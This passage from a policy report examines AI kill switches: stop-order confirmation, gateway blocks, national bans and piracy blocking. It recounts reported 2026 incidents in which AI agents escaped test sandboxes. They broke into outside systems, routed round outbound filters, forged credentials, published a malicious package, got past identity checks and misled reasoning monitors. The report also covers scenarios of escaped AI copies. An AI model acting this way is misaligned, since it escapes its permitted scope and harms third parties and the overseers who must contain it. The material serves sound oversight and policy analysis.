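Flores is more useful on adoption, the weak point of both AGTP and AIGCSEP. According to Flores, a few large mail providers required certain protocols from anyone who wanted to reach their users, and everyone else followed because otherwise they could reach nobody. Governments could do the same by buying AI services only from companies that use the protocol. Flores would also require the protocol for any AI service that minors can access.

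The purchasing rule is weaker than its email counterpart. A large mail provider can refuse to deliver a message to its users, but a government that declines to buy an AI service doesn't stop anyone else from using it. The rule also wouldn't make private websites reject unverified agents. The condition about minors could affect more services, since children can use almost any public chatbot that doesn't check ages.

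If Flores is right about the history, email shows that a checkpoint can spread without a law covering the whole industry, but it is poor evidence that the checkpoint will be neutral. The technical checks are the same for every sender, but the big providers chose which ones to require, and they decide whose reputation is good enough. A small sender that they misjudge has little recourse. A government in their position would have the same power over AI companies and more political reasons to use it.

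Flores declares a direct interest in the proposal, as an education technology developer who has written an Internet-Draft and open-source software for this kind of standard. The account of how email providers forced adoption therefore comes from someone who would benefit if governments did the same, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Flores also considers a stronger version, in which the party running the check would answer to the user rather than the AI company, but sets it aside for now: "This layer has to exist before anyone can argue about who holds it." Howlett puts off much the same question. Waiting is a problem because whoever runs the first version will be hard to replace once companies have built their systems around it.

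### An order sent is not an order obeyed

Whoever holds the switch also has to find out whether it worked. In *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, an Internet-Draft from August, the independent researcher A. T. Abak (2026) separates six facts that a careless system might record as "stopped". The right-hand column applies them to the travel agent.

| Fact | What could still go wrong |
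|---|---|
| Someone decided to stop the agent | Nobody sends the order |
| The issuer's software created and sent the order | The order gets stuck in the issuer's own systems |
| The order left the issuer's systems | A relay loses it on the way |
| The handler received the order and matched it to the one sent | The handler refuses to carry it out |
| The handler applied the order | A copy of the agent is running elsewhere |
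| Someone observed that the agent had stopped | The observer was watching only one of its tasks |

Evidence for one of these facts doesn't establish the next. For example, a message that a relay has "accepted" or "queued" an order doesn't show that the handler received it. Abak requires handlers that report a result to distinguish four outcomes: applied, refused, no effect and unknown. Even "applied" is only the handler's own account, so independent confirmation requires an observer whom neither the handler nor the issuer controls.

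A missing reply is also ambiguous, because the order may have been lost, or the handler may have obeyed it and only the reply was lost. Under Abak's rule, nobody may treat an unconfirmed safety order as delivered, so the issuer has to decide whether to resend it, escalate or alert a person.

Howlett's stop-order procedure has no step for the handler to confirm receipt. The issuer signs the ledger entry, so the entry proves that the issuer gave the order but not that the agent stopped. Howlett provides for revoking an agent that fails to honour an order, but the authority must first notice the failure.

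In an invented example, a regulator orders a halt to 1,000 registered agents. Handlers confirm 940 of the orders, ten fail with an error and 50 get no reply. Of the 940, handlers report that they applied 900 and refused 25, and they cannot tell what happened to the other 15. The regulator has 900 reported stops and 100 cases to chase, any of which might involve a dangerous agent. Abak requires this kind of accounting from anyone who claims that a set of orders is complete. The accounting works only for a fixed list of agents, so even with 1,000 confirmed stops, the regulator would learn nothing about agents that never registered.

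A stop order for one agent goes to one handler, but a revocation has to reach every gateway the agent might try, which is a much larger number. Posting the revocation to the registry doesn't show that any gateway has acted on it.

### The version already on sale

Companies can already buy a much narrower kill switch for their own agents. On 3 November 2026 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released an "AI Kill Switch" as part of Falcon Guardian, its product for monitoring and controlling agents. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), the switch blocks an agent's access to its AI models at a gateway, either CrowdStrike's own or another vendor's. It doesn't shut down the model provider.

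This works because a typical agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly sends requests to a model for its next instruction. If the company routes those requests through a gateway, an administrator can block them there, and the program stops getting instructions. Anything it has already started, such as a large file transfer, may continue.

Sources differ on whether the product can already stop agents on the machines where they run. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes a press release in which CrowdStrike says a defender can also terminate an agent "where it runs" and stop it from launching again. EconoTimes reported that only the gateway block was available at launch and that CrowdStrike had given no date for ending agents on the machines themselves. The EconoTimes account fits CrowdStrike's own blog summary (2026), which describes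 control over model access now and a "foundation" for wider containment.

A gateway block does not stop an agent that runs a model on its own machine or reaches one through an employee's personal account. Large companies may also have several gateways to connect. In a CrowdStrike press release, Anuraag Gutgutia of the software company TrueFoundry said that customers build AI applications "across multiple frameworks and gateways".

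The block does not undo damage either. Slashdot also quotes Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who called the switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button" because it cannot recall messages the agent has sent or data it has read. Kaushik added that it might fail if an attacker had compromised the security system.

Stopping agents this way is still far easier inside one organisation than across the internet. As with a dedicated port, the company can use its own firewall to block any route to a model that avoids the gateway. It can also keep a list of its agents. It doesn't need to persuade rival firms or foreign governments to recognise its authority, because its own administrator gives the order, and CrowdStrike's system records who gave it. The company can act soon after noticing a problem, and vendors use that speed to sell their products. SecurityBrief quotes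 Ankur Shah, whose company Straiker sells a competing switch, saying that "'open a ticket' is not an incident response plan" for software that works around the clock.

The company can also judge better than a regulator what a shutdown will break. In September, before CrowdStrike had a kill switch, its representative Shipley told SiliconANGLE that only the customer would know how critical a given asset was. A hospital can find out whether an agent orders blood or schedules the window cleaning, but a regulator who halts every agent of a certain type usually can't do so in time. If the hospital makes a mistake, its own staff will notice and can turn the agent back on.

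A company's switch doesn't have to be neutral as a regulator's does, because the company decides only about its own agents. A regulator could require every company to install such a gateway and obey official stop orders. But it would depend on each firm to comply, as it would with a firewall rule for AGTP, and it would have to confirm that its orders had reached thousands of firms.

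## The 2026 containment failures: what a network switch could have stopped

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported containment failures, incidents in which an AI system acts outside its intended environment. A company should be able to stop its own agents easily when it tests them on its own machines. The two companies' accounts, and an earlier one from Alibaba, are detailed enough to show what a network-level switch would have changed.

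During an internal test of hacking skills in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline. The news led Anthropic to search its own logs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during similar tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case.

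The Alibaba incident is older. *Let It Flow*, a technical paper published by an Alibaba team in December 2025, describes an agent called ROME that used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency during training without being asked to. The incident only made headlines in March 2026, in reports such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

| Incident | When it began | Who noticed, and how long after | What ended it |
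|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Agents reached the internet on 8 July 2026 and Hugging Face's servers on 11 July | Hugging Face, within five days of the break-in; OpenAI, after eight days | Hugging Face removed the intruder; OpenAI stopped the test |
| Three intrusions by Claude models | April 2026 at the earliest | Anthropic, up to about three months later | The runs finished before Anthropic knew |
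| A fourth intrusion by a Claude model | January 2026 | Anthropic, about seven months later | The run finished before Anthropic knew |
| ROME at Alibaba | Before December 2025; the paper gives no date | Alibaba Cloud's firewall; the paper gives no delay | The paper does not say |

### Did the network show the problem?

Flores, whose email-style protocol for AI came up earlier, argues in the CircleID article that ordinary network infrastructure was "the one surface where the problem was always visible" in these cases.

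A network switch fits Alibaba's case best. Early one morning, the firewall reported a burst of rule violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The firewall could not show the cause, and according to *Let It Flow*, the team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside hacker. The violations came back at irregular intervals over several training runs, and the team traced them to the AI agent only by matching the firewall's alert times to the model's logs.

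OpenAI's network monitoring detected the problem early, but the company kept testing. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged a machine scanning the research network on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Responders correctly traced the scan to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. The alert that finally led to a shutdown, on 19 July, came from unusual account and permission activity, not from network traffic.

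Anthropic had the evidence in its own records, but nobody had looked. It acknowledges that it and the partner that built the tests could have reviewed the network logs more thoroughly. The two victim organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either. "Visible" in Flores's sense therefore means only that someone could have seen the problem.

Network evidence has one advantage over the newer method of having an AI monitor read a model's written reasoning. A firewall records a connection regardless of the model's reasoning, which can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested such monitors on its incidents, they missed the incident Anthropic found most worrying because the model's reasoning led them to treat it as a simulation. But OpenAI found that its own reasoning monitors, which it had not switched on for the test, would have alerted its security team more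 than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Laboratories therefore have good reason to use both network records and reasoning monitors.

This kind of monitoring works best at the edge of the laboratory's network. A single outgoing connection is cause for alarm in a test environment that should have no internet access, but on a public carrier's network it looks like ordinary web browsing.

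When Anthropic searched for further incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. The four known incidents involved seven test runs, so there were about 1.3 million flagged transcripts for each of those runs. Anthropic deliberately made the search broad and had an AI model review the flagged transcripts. But a switch that cut the connection at every such sign would have interrupted an enormous amount of harmless work.

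Some tests give the model internet access. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. An alarm for any outgoing connection would have been useless, because the connections were allowed.

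### Detecting, attributing and stopping

Hugging Face contained the intrusion before anyone there knew whose AI was behind it. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company removed the intruder, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the matter to the police. The company had worked out that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not which model it used or whether that model ran at an AI company or on the attacker's own machines.

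The traffic contained few clues because it came from many short-lived environments and passed through public web services. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents in separate test environments between 7 and 13 July. Some agents had also taken over an application on another company's cloud and used it as a relay.

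On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Even after its alert on the 19th, OpenAI saw no connection. The next day its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Its own investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. These details tied the intrusion to OpenAI's test.

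Neither company could have made this match alone. To trace such an attack quickly, a regulator would need the power to make victims and AI companies compare evidence, and to know which companies to ask.

Stopping the attack at Hugging Face didn't stop the agents, which turned back to OpenAI's internal networks between 13 and 19 July and gained full control of a research cluster. Only OpenAI could halt them at the source. It began stopping the test runs on 19 July and cut off outgoing traffic from the research environment on 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that everything using that family of models had been shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. Abak's distinction between an order to stop and proof that everything has stopped therefore matters even inside a single company.

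While investigating, Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack logs, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It used GLM-5.2 instead, a downloadable model it could run on its own machines. A network switch that cut off all AI traffic during an attack would also deny other defenders access to commercial models, and many of them have no model of their own.

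### Which switch would have helped

A working outbound filter, which blocks connections from the test environment to the internet, would have helped Anthropic most. The company and its partner believed the environments were isolated, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked. The filter also would not have disrupted the tests, since they did not need the internet.

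On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound filter blocked one agent's attempt to connect. The agent then got out through an internal service that OpenAI had allowed to reach the internet so that agents could install software. OpenAI closed that exception on 20 July. It could have done so earlier, but some legitimate research depended on it. Researchers who investigated the incident doubt that tighter security will be enough as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

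Alibaba's firewall flagged the violations, but they kept recurring. A stricter firewall rule might have blocked the suspicious traffic, but only ending the run could have stopped the agent from misusing the chips inside the training cluster.

A provider-level switch would have worked in every case if someone had used it in time. OpenAI could have stopped its test on 27 June. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its review, but the intrusions had ended long before then. Each run had lasted between 10 and 34 hours, leaving plenty of time to intervene if anyone had been watching.

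OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases. Agents can do a lot in 30 minutes, even though that is a quick response for people. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that the agents carried out more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, which averages more than 70 every half hour.

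Even an automatic response can come too late. One of the Claude models published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 computers had downloaded and run it, and the model had used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's systems.

The easiest switch to build might be a way for the agent to quit its task. In the January incident, the model broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and couldn't. OpenAI's agents also persisted with apparently impossible problems, and the company is now training its models to stop safely instead. A way to quit only works if the model chooses to use it, so it can only supplement a switch that people control.

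A national block would have done little, mainly because a government has to know about an incident before it can order a block. By the time OpenAI and Hugging Face had identified the source, the intrusion had been over for a week, and nobody knew about Anthropic's incidents for months. Laws that require companies to report incidents don't solve this problem, because the duty to report begins only when the company knows about the incident, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out.

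The block would also have targeted the wrong traffic. OpenAI's agents were working in a research environment, not through ChatGPT, and they reached Hugging Face partly through other companies' services. Blocking OpenAI's public addresses would have cut off its customers but left those routes open.

Closing a dedicated AI port such as AGTP's would probably not have affected any of these incidents, because the agents could reach their target websites on ordinary web ports.

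Requiring services to check identities is a more serious proposal, and the PyPI incident gives some idea of how it might work. To publish its package, the Claude model needed an account, which required an email address, and the email services it tried first required a phone number. It couldn't find a free number or get money to buy one. These checks slowed it down considerably, but it eventually got around them because one free email provider required no phone number and PyPI had not blocked that provider.

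A badge system like Howlett's would also be vulnerable to stolen and forged credentials. OpenAI's agents used real people's Hugging Face credentials, which they found exposed online, and later forged administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's internal services.

### When the AI has spread beyond data centres

As far as the disclosures show, all these models stayed on computers their developers controlled or rented, even while their actions reached other companies' servers. Stopping a run therefore stopped the agent. Stopping a model would be much harder if it copied itself to machines its developer did not control.

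*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* considers this case in an appendix on emergency shutdowns. Authorities would first have to find the hardware running the AI, for example by tracing its IP address. In the optimistic scenario, the AI has reached only a few data centres, which authorities can easily locate and shut off. In the pessimistic scenario, many copies run on home computers or on a botnet, a network of machines that an attacker has secretly taken over. The paper warns that finding them could then be "effectively impossible".

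Tracing works in the first scenario because someone can follow each step from the address to the machine. Suppose a hospital records an attack from an address. Public registries show that the address belongs to a cloud company. The company's records show which customer was using the address at the time of the attack, and its staff can switch off the machine.

Outside data centres, this chain often breaks. A family's devices usually share one address, and some internet providers put many households behind the same one, so the address doesn't identify the infected computer. The provider may also give the address to someone else the next day. If the AI uses relays, as OpenAI's agents did, the hospital sees only the last relay, and investigators need records from the company behind each earlier one, perhaps in several countries.

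The number of machines matters as well, because a single surviving copy can start spreading again. Suppose investigators have a 95 per cent chance of finding and stopping each copy, independently of the others. Their chance of stopping all *n* copies is then 0.95 to the power *n*, which is about 60 per cent for ten copies but less than 1 per cent for a hundred. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each copy, they would have only a 37 per cent chance of stopping a thousand. These success rates are invented, and the calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the AI makes no new copies during the search.

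Size offers some protection for now because the most capable models need data-centre hardware, but smaller models can run without it. ROME has 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, but uses only about 3 billion at a time, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. A good home computer can run a model of that size. Open-weight models spread without escaping, because anyone can download them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that followed the Hugging Face incident, does not cover open-weight models as written, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), posted by the office of Ted Lieu, who co-wrote the bill.

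In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that governments should prepare before an AI spreads. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers human extinction a likely result of current AI development. Their "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional means for a legitimate authority to halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary, which makes it much broader than a device for cutting connections. It could have several levels, letting an authority respond to a limited danger without stopping everything.

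The design relies mainly on controlling specialised chips, not network traffic. This makes sense because few places hold such chips in large numbers, but the plan weakens as capable models come to need less hardware. *Technical Requirements* rates the technology for monitoring data centres as ready, while the equivalent for consumer computers has no working prototypes. Barnett and Scher leave open how much spread would make an Off Switch unworkable, and how the world would shut down a capable AI that had already escaped. They suggest looking at how people have dealt with computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine.

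Network services could still slow the spread. *Technical Requirements* suggests that cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms verify their customers' identities, or at least check that they are human, to make it harder for an escaped AI to rent computers or earn money. The AI would need only one company with weak checks, as with the email provider in the PyPI case, but if there were fewer such companies, it would spread more slowly and there would be more time to find the copies.

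If all this failed, the paper lists some last resorts for further research, which are shutting down parts of the electricity grid, using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area, and deploying cyber weapons. It describes their effectiveness as uncertain. Cutting the power would also shut down much else that people in the area depend on, and it would leave the AI's files intact on every computer that had stored them, so the AI could run again when the power came back.

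## When governments blocked AI services: Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia

At least three governments have blocked a chatbot nationwide, though for reasons other than the containment failures of 2026, which a national block would have done little about. Italy acted against ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in 2025, both times over personal data. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to create sexual images of real people without their consent.

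| Case | Start | Legal ground | Who acted to cut access | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 31 March 2023 | EU data protection law | OpenAI, under a regulator's order | OpenAI restored access on 28 April after making changes |
| DeepSeek, Italy | 30 January 2025 | EU data protection law | DeepSeek withdrew its app, but its website stayed up | The ban was still in force in March 2026 |
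| Grok, Indonesia | 10 January 2026 | A 2020 regulation on private online services | The communications ministry | The ministry threatened a permanent ban |
| Grok, Malaysia | 11 January 2026 | A 1998 communications law | The communications regulator | The regulator lifted the restriction after X confirmed new safeguards |

### ChatGPT's four weeks offline in Italy

On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT suffered a data breach involving users' personal details and conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order against OpenAI. According to *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023), the Garante found that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data and had no proper legal basis for training its models on it. The Garante also found that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information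 about people and that nothing kept children under 13 from using it.

The order relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a regulator limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. ChatGPT can't answer a question without processing it, so in practice OpenAI could obey only by no longer serving people in Italy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder (2023). *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, describes how OpenAI then refused connections from Italian IP addresses. This was a provider-level switch, which the company used on a regulator's order. Because OpenAI turned users away at its own servers, it didn't risk blocking unrelated websites, which can happen when internet providers do the blocking.

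The two sides began talking within days. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records an email from OpenAI on 3 April, a video meeting on 5 April and two letters offering to cooperate. It then sets nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get the ban suspended:

- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training
- let people object to that use, whether or not they had an account
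- let people correct false information about themselves, or have it erased
- show the privacy notice to users before they registered
- change the legal basis it claimed for training on users' data
- let users object to training on their own conversations
- ask everyone in Italy for their age and turn away those who said they were under 18

The other two conditions required OpenAI to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and to submit a plan for real age checks by 31 May.

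OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restores ChatGPT in Italy, Addresses Regulator Demands* (2023). Some of the changes also applied outside Italy, including a form that let users across Europe keep their conversations out of training, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

### DeepSeek and the limits of an order

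The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what data they collected and whether they stored it in China. It gave them 20 days to answer, according to its press notice from that day, *AI* (2025). They answered on 29 January, and on 30 January the Garante banned them from processing Italians' data.

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) explains why the regulator didn't wait. The companies replied that they had never entered the Italian market, did not plan to and were not subject to the GDPR. They had already removed their app from Italian app stores. The Garante concluded that they were plainly serving people in Italy and had broken the law by publishing an incomplete privacy policy only in English, storing data in China without the required safeguards and failing to appoint a representative in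 the EU.

But on the day of the order, the Garante found that DeepSeek's website still worked and that registered users could log in. Removing the app from the stores had only made it harder for new users to get. The order was addressed to the two companies and gave no instructions to internet providers. It warned of criminal penalties and fines, which are hard to enforce against companies that have no office in Europe and deny that the law applies to them.

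The order also didn't affect DeepSeek's model itself, which is freely available, as the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen points out. Someone in Milan could download it and run it at home, or use a copy that another company hosted.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia's communications ministry announced on 10 January 2026 that it had temporarily blocked access to Grok. An official said initial findings showed that Grok lacked effective safeguards against making pornography from photos of real Indonesians (Michigan Public, 2026). The legal basis was a 2020 ministerial regulation on private operators of electronic systems, according to VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*.

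Malaysia's regulator followed on Sunday. According to SoyaCincau (2026), a Malaysian technology site, it had sent notices to xAI and to X, Musk's social network, on 3 and 8 January to demand technical safeguards against content that might break Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act. X replied on 7 and 9 January that it relied mainly on users to report bad images. The regulator considered this inadequate because the risk came from the tool's design.

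Grok is harder to block at the network level when people use it inside X, because an internet provider may see only an encrypted connection to X. Unless X runs Grok under a separate name or address, a government that wants to stop the feature has to either persuade X to switch it off or block the entire social network. MLex's *Indonesia temporarily cuts access to Grok AI feature on X platform* (2026) describes Indonesia's measure as aimed at this feature.

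Malaysia restored access after a meeting at which X confirmed that it had put the necessary safeguards in place. The Vibes reported that the regulator acted on "clarifications and initial confirmations" and said it would keep monitoring. This was a weaker test than Italy's list of requirements for ChatGPT. Anyone could check whether OpenAI had published a notice or added an age question, but verifying that an image generator no longer produces a certain kind of picture is much harder because users keep finding new ways to ask for it.

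### Did the ban stop people using ChatGPT?

Economists were interested in Italy's ChatGPT ban because it began without warning and left neighbouring countries unaffected, so they could use those countries as a comparison group. For example, if Italian programmers' output fell by 10 per cent in a week when French programmers' output fell by 4 per cent, economists would attribute the other 6 percentage points to the ban.

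Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, made this comparison for over 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two working days and then recovered. That figure is based on one measure, the chance that a programmer with a listed employer or other affiliation published a software release on a given day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from its normal level of about 2.4 per cent. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

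Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), for which they studied more than 36,000 users over four working days before the ban and four after it. They found no significant fall in overall output, although Italians resolved fewer of the reported problems in their projects. Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two days of the ban. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they couldn't recognise, or had been distracting them.

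In a newer study, *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found evidence to the contrary after following 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. Productivity in Italy fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by 15.2 per cent and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. The studies define beginners differently, but the length of the observation period probably matters more. Someone may cope well without a tool for a few days and still fall behind over a month, so the longer study is the better guide to a block that lasts weeks.

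The ban affected financial analysts as well as programmers. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same companies. The Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban, and forecasts became less accurate. These programmers and analysts were using ChatGPT lawfully and had no part in OpenAI's privacy failings, so the ban was imprecise even though it blocked only one service. All these results describe a chatbot that was a few months old. Today's agents do much more of people's work, so a similar ban would probably do more harm.

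Many Italians looked for a way around the ban, usually a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through another country so that a website sees a foreign address. On the first working day after the ban, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 percentage points higher on Google's index than Kreitmeir and Raschky expected from trends in other EU countries. The difference averaged about 21 points over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from, rose by roughly 9 per cent. Searches don't show how many people got around the ban, and Tor users may have had other reasons for using it.

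Even so, the ban reduced use. Bertomeu and colleagues ran AI-detection software on analysts' reports and found less AI-written text in the Italian ones. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers forbid VPNs on work computers, which may help explain why some professionals didn't get around the ban. The ban therefore worked best on people who followed their employers' rules. A user planning a cyberattack could easily have avoided it, yet stopping such users would be the main purpose of a kill switch.

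### The model keeps running elsewhere

During the four-week Italian ban, ChatGPT kept answering users in France, Brazil and Japan. OpenAI kept running the same model and only refused requests from Italian addresses. The model would also have kept running if internet providers had blocked the service, since that too would have stopped only the requests.

This limits what a national block can do about a dangerous AI agent. As in the train-ticket example, the agent runs in the AI company's cloud, and a block on Italian users doesn't affect the connections it opens from there. If an agent in an American data centre were attacking a hospital in Rome on behalf of someone in Canada, there would be no Italian user to cut off, and the attack would continue.

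Italy could try to block the agent's addresses instead, with the usual risks of over-blocking and evasion. To stop the agent itself, Italy would need cooperation from the company running it or from the government of the country where its computers are located.

### Blocking as bargaining pressure

A company that wants to keep its users in a country has a reason to negotiate if it loses them. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI made its changes in 2023 because a regulator forced it to, and contrasts this with the later fine, which a court annulled. The concessions also took little work, since OpenAI had to add notices, forms and an age question but did not have to retrain or withdraw its models.

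DeepSeek's companies said they had no interest in the Italian market, so the Garante had little leverage over them. The DeepSeek ban has lasted longer than the ChatGPT ban partly because the companies offered no concessions to have it lifted.

The effect of the Grok blocks is less clear. Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026) notes that xAI had restricted image generation to paying subscribers two days before Indonesia acted, when governments from Europe to Asia were already condemning the images. Malaysia blocked Grok after X had twice offered little more than user reporting, and X then confirmed the safeguards the regulator wanted. This suggests the block helped, but X was under pressure from many governments at once.

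The size of a country's market limits what its government can obtain by blocking an AI service. Suppose a country provides 3 per cent of an AI company's revenue. The company might accept changes that cost 1 per cent of its revenue to get those users back, but it would have little commercial reason to shut down a model that earns half its income. It might still comply if it expected larger countries to copy the block. Stopping a dangerous model everywhere is a far larger demand than the Garante made of OpenAI, and a small country acting alone would probably fail to achieve it.

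The pressure also fades once access returns. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, partly because the company had not run the information campaign the regulator had ordered. The campaign was one of the two conditions with deadlines after the ban was due to end. A regulator using a block as leverage should therefore get its most important demands met before lifting it.

Regulators can also apply pressure without blocking users' access to a service. In August 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. The Cross-Border Data Forum also describes how the same regulator persuaded Meta to pause similar training for nearly a year. Both measures dealt directly with the training the regulator objected to.

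### Who gets blocked

The Garante used the same legal power against an American company and a Chinese one. It has also blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, over risks to minors. DeepSeek's ban was harsher than ChatGPT's, with no conditions for lifting it, but the companies' behaviour explains much of the difference. OpenAI offered within days to cooperate, while DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it. The Garante also gave DeepSeek more warning than OpenAI, by sending it a request for information first. Two cases are too few to rule out that DeepSeek's nationality also played a part.

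The differences between countries are larger. The GDPR applies throughout the EU, and regulators in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also investigated ChatGPT. By March 2026, the Cross-Border Data Forum had found no final decision on ChatGPT's launch period from any European regulator other than Italy's. Users in Italy lost the service for four weeks over practices that were the same in France, where it stayed available.

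Other tools besides Grok could produce fake images of real people. Garante (2026) describes a formal warning to people who use such tools, naming ChatGPT and Clothoff alongside Grok. The warning makes users responsible for what they create and leaves the services running, whereas Indonesia and Malaysia held the company responsible and blocked Grok. Experts told Ang (2026) that government action was likely inevitable because Grok had made such images so easy to create. That ease could justify treating Grok more severely, if the regulator also tested its rivals. Malaysia at least gave X two chances to respond and published its reasons for rejecting the answers.

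A court ruling has since revealed another source of unequal treatment. In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled OpenAI's fine. Under the GDPR, a company based in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator, even for services it offers across the EU. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European base in February 2024, after the Garante had opened its case but before it imposed the fine. The court held that the Garante should then have handed the case to the Irish regulator, even though the alleged violations predated the recognition. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, as PPC Land (2026) notes, and it did not rule on the 2023 ban.

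The rule applies equally to every company, but it benefits those that can afford a European office. OpenAI gained a single lead regulator by establishing itself in Ireland while a case against it was under way elsewhere. Any national regulator can act separately against a company with no base in the EU, as the Garante did with DeepSeek.

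## Anti-piracy blocking in Italy and Spain: how often legitimate services are cut off

Governments have blocked too few chatbots to show how often a network block cuts off legitimate services. There is much more evidence from efforts to stop football piracy. Italy and Spain order internet providers to block pirate streams at short notice, week after week, and researchers have measured what else went offline.

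### How an address gets onto Italy's blocklist

Italy's Piracy Shield is an online platform that passes blocking requests from copyright holders to internet providers. The communications regulator, AGCOM, has run it since 1 February 2024. According to AGCOM's *Guida all'Accreditamento* (2025), anyone who owns or licenses the rights to live broadcasts may apply to submit site names and IP addresses. Internet providers must block each one within 30 minutes.

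An order from June 2026 shows the procedure. Sky Italia expected pirates to show the new season of *House of the Dragon* and complained to AGCOM about one website. According to AGCOM's *Determina N. 162/26/DDA* (2026), officials checked the site, found that it offered Sky's channel and gave internet providers 24 hours to block its domain name. Sky could then add more domain names and IP addresses through Piracy Shield without a new order. For each one, it had to supply evidence and declare, on its own responsibility, that the address was used "predominantly" for piracy, a term the law does not define.

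The platform stores the evidence for these later additions but blocks them automatically, with no assessment by AGCOM or the provider, according to *90th Minute* (2025) by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, most of them at the University of Twente. No judge approves the blocks beforehand either, although a company can challenge AGCOM's order in an administrative court afterwards.

At launch, the platform had no unblocking procedure. Parliament added one in October 2024, with a five-day limit, for owners who can show that their address isn't being used for anything illegal. But owners first have to discover the block. AGCOM has reportedly refused requests for the full list, and in 2025 it introduced a web page that checks one name or address at a time. Under the June 2026 order, internet providers have ten working days to object to a block, which stays in force in the meantime.

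### Google Drive and 510 smaller sites

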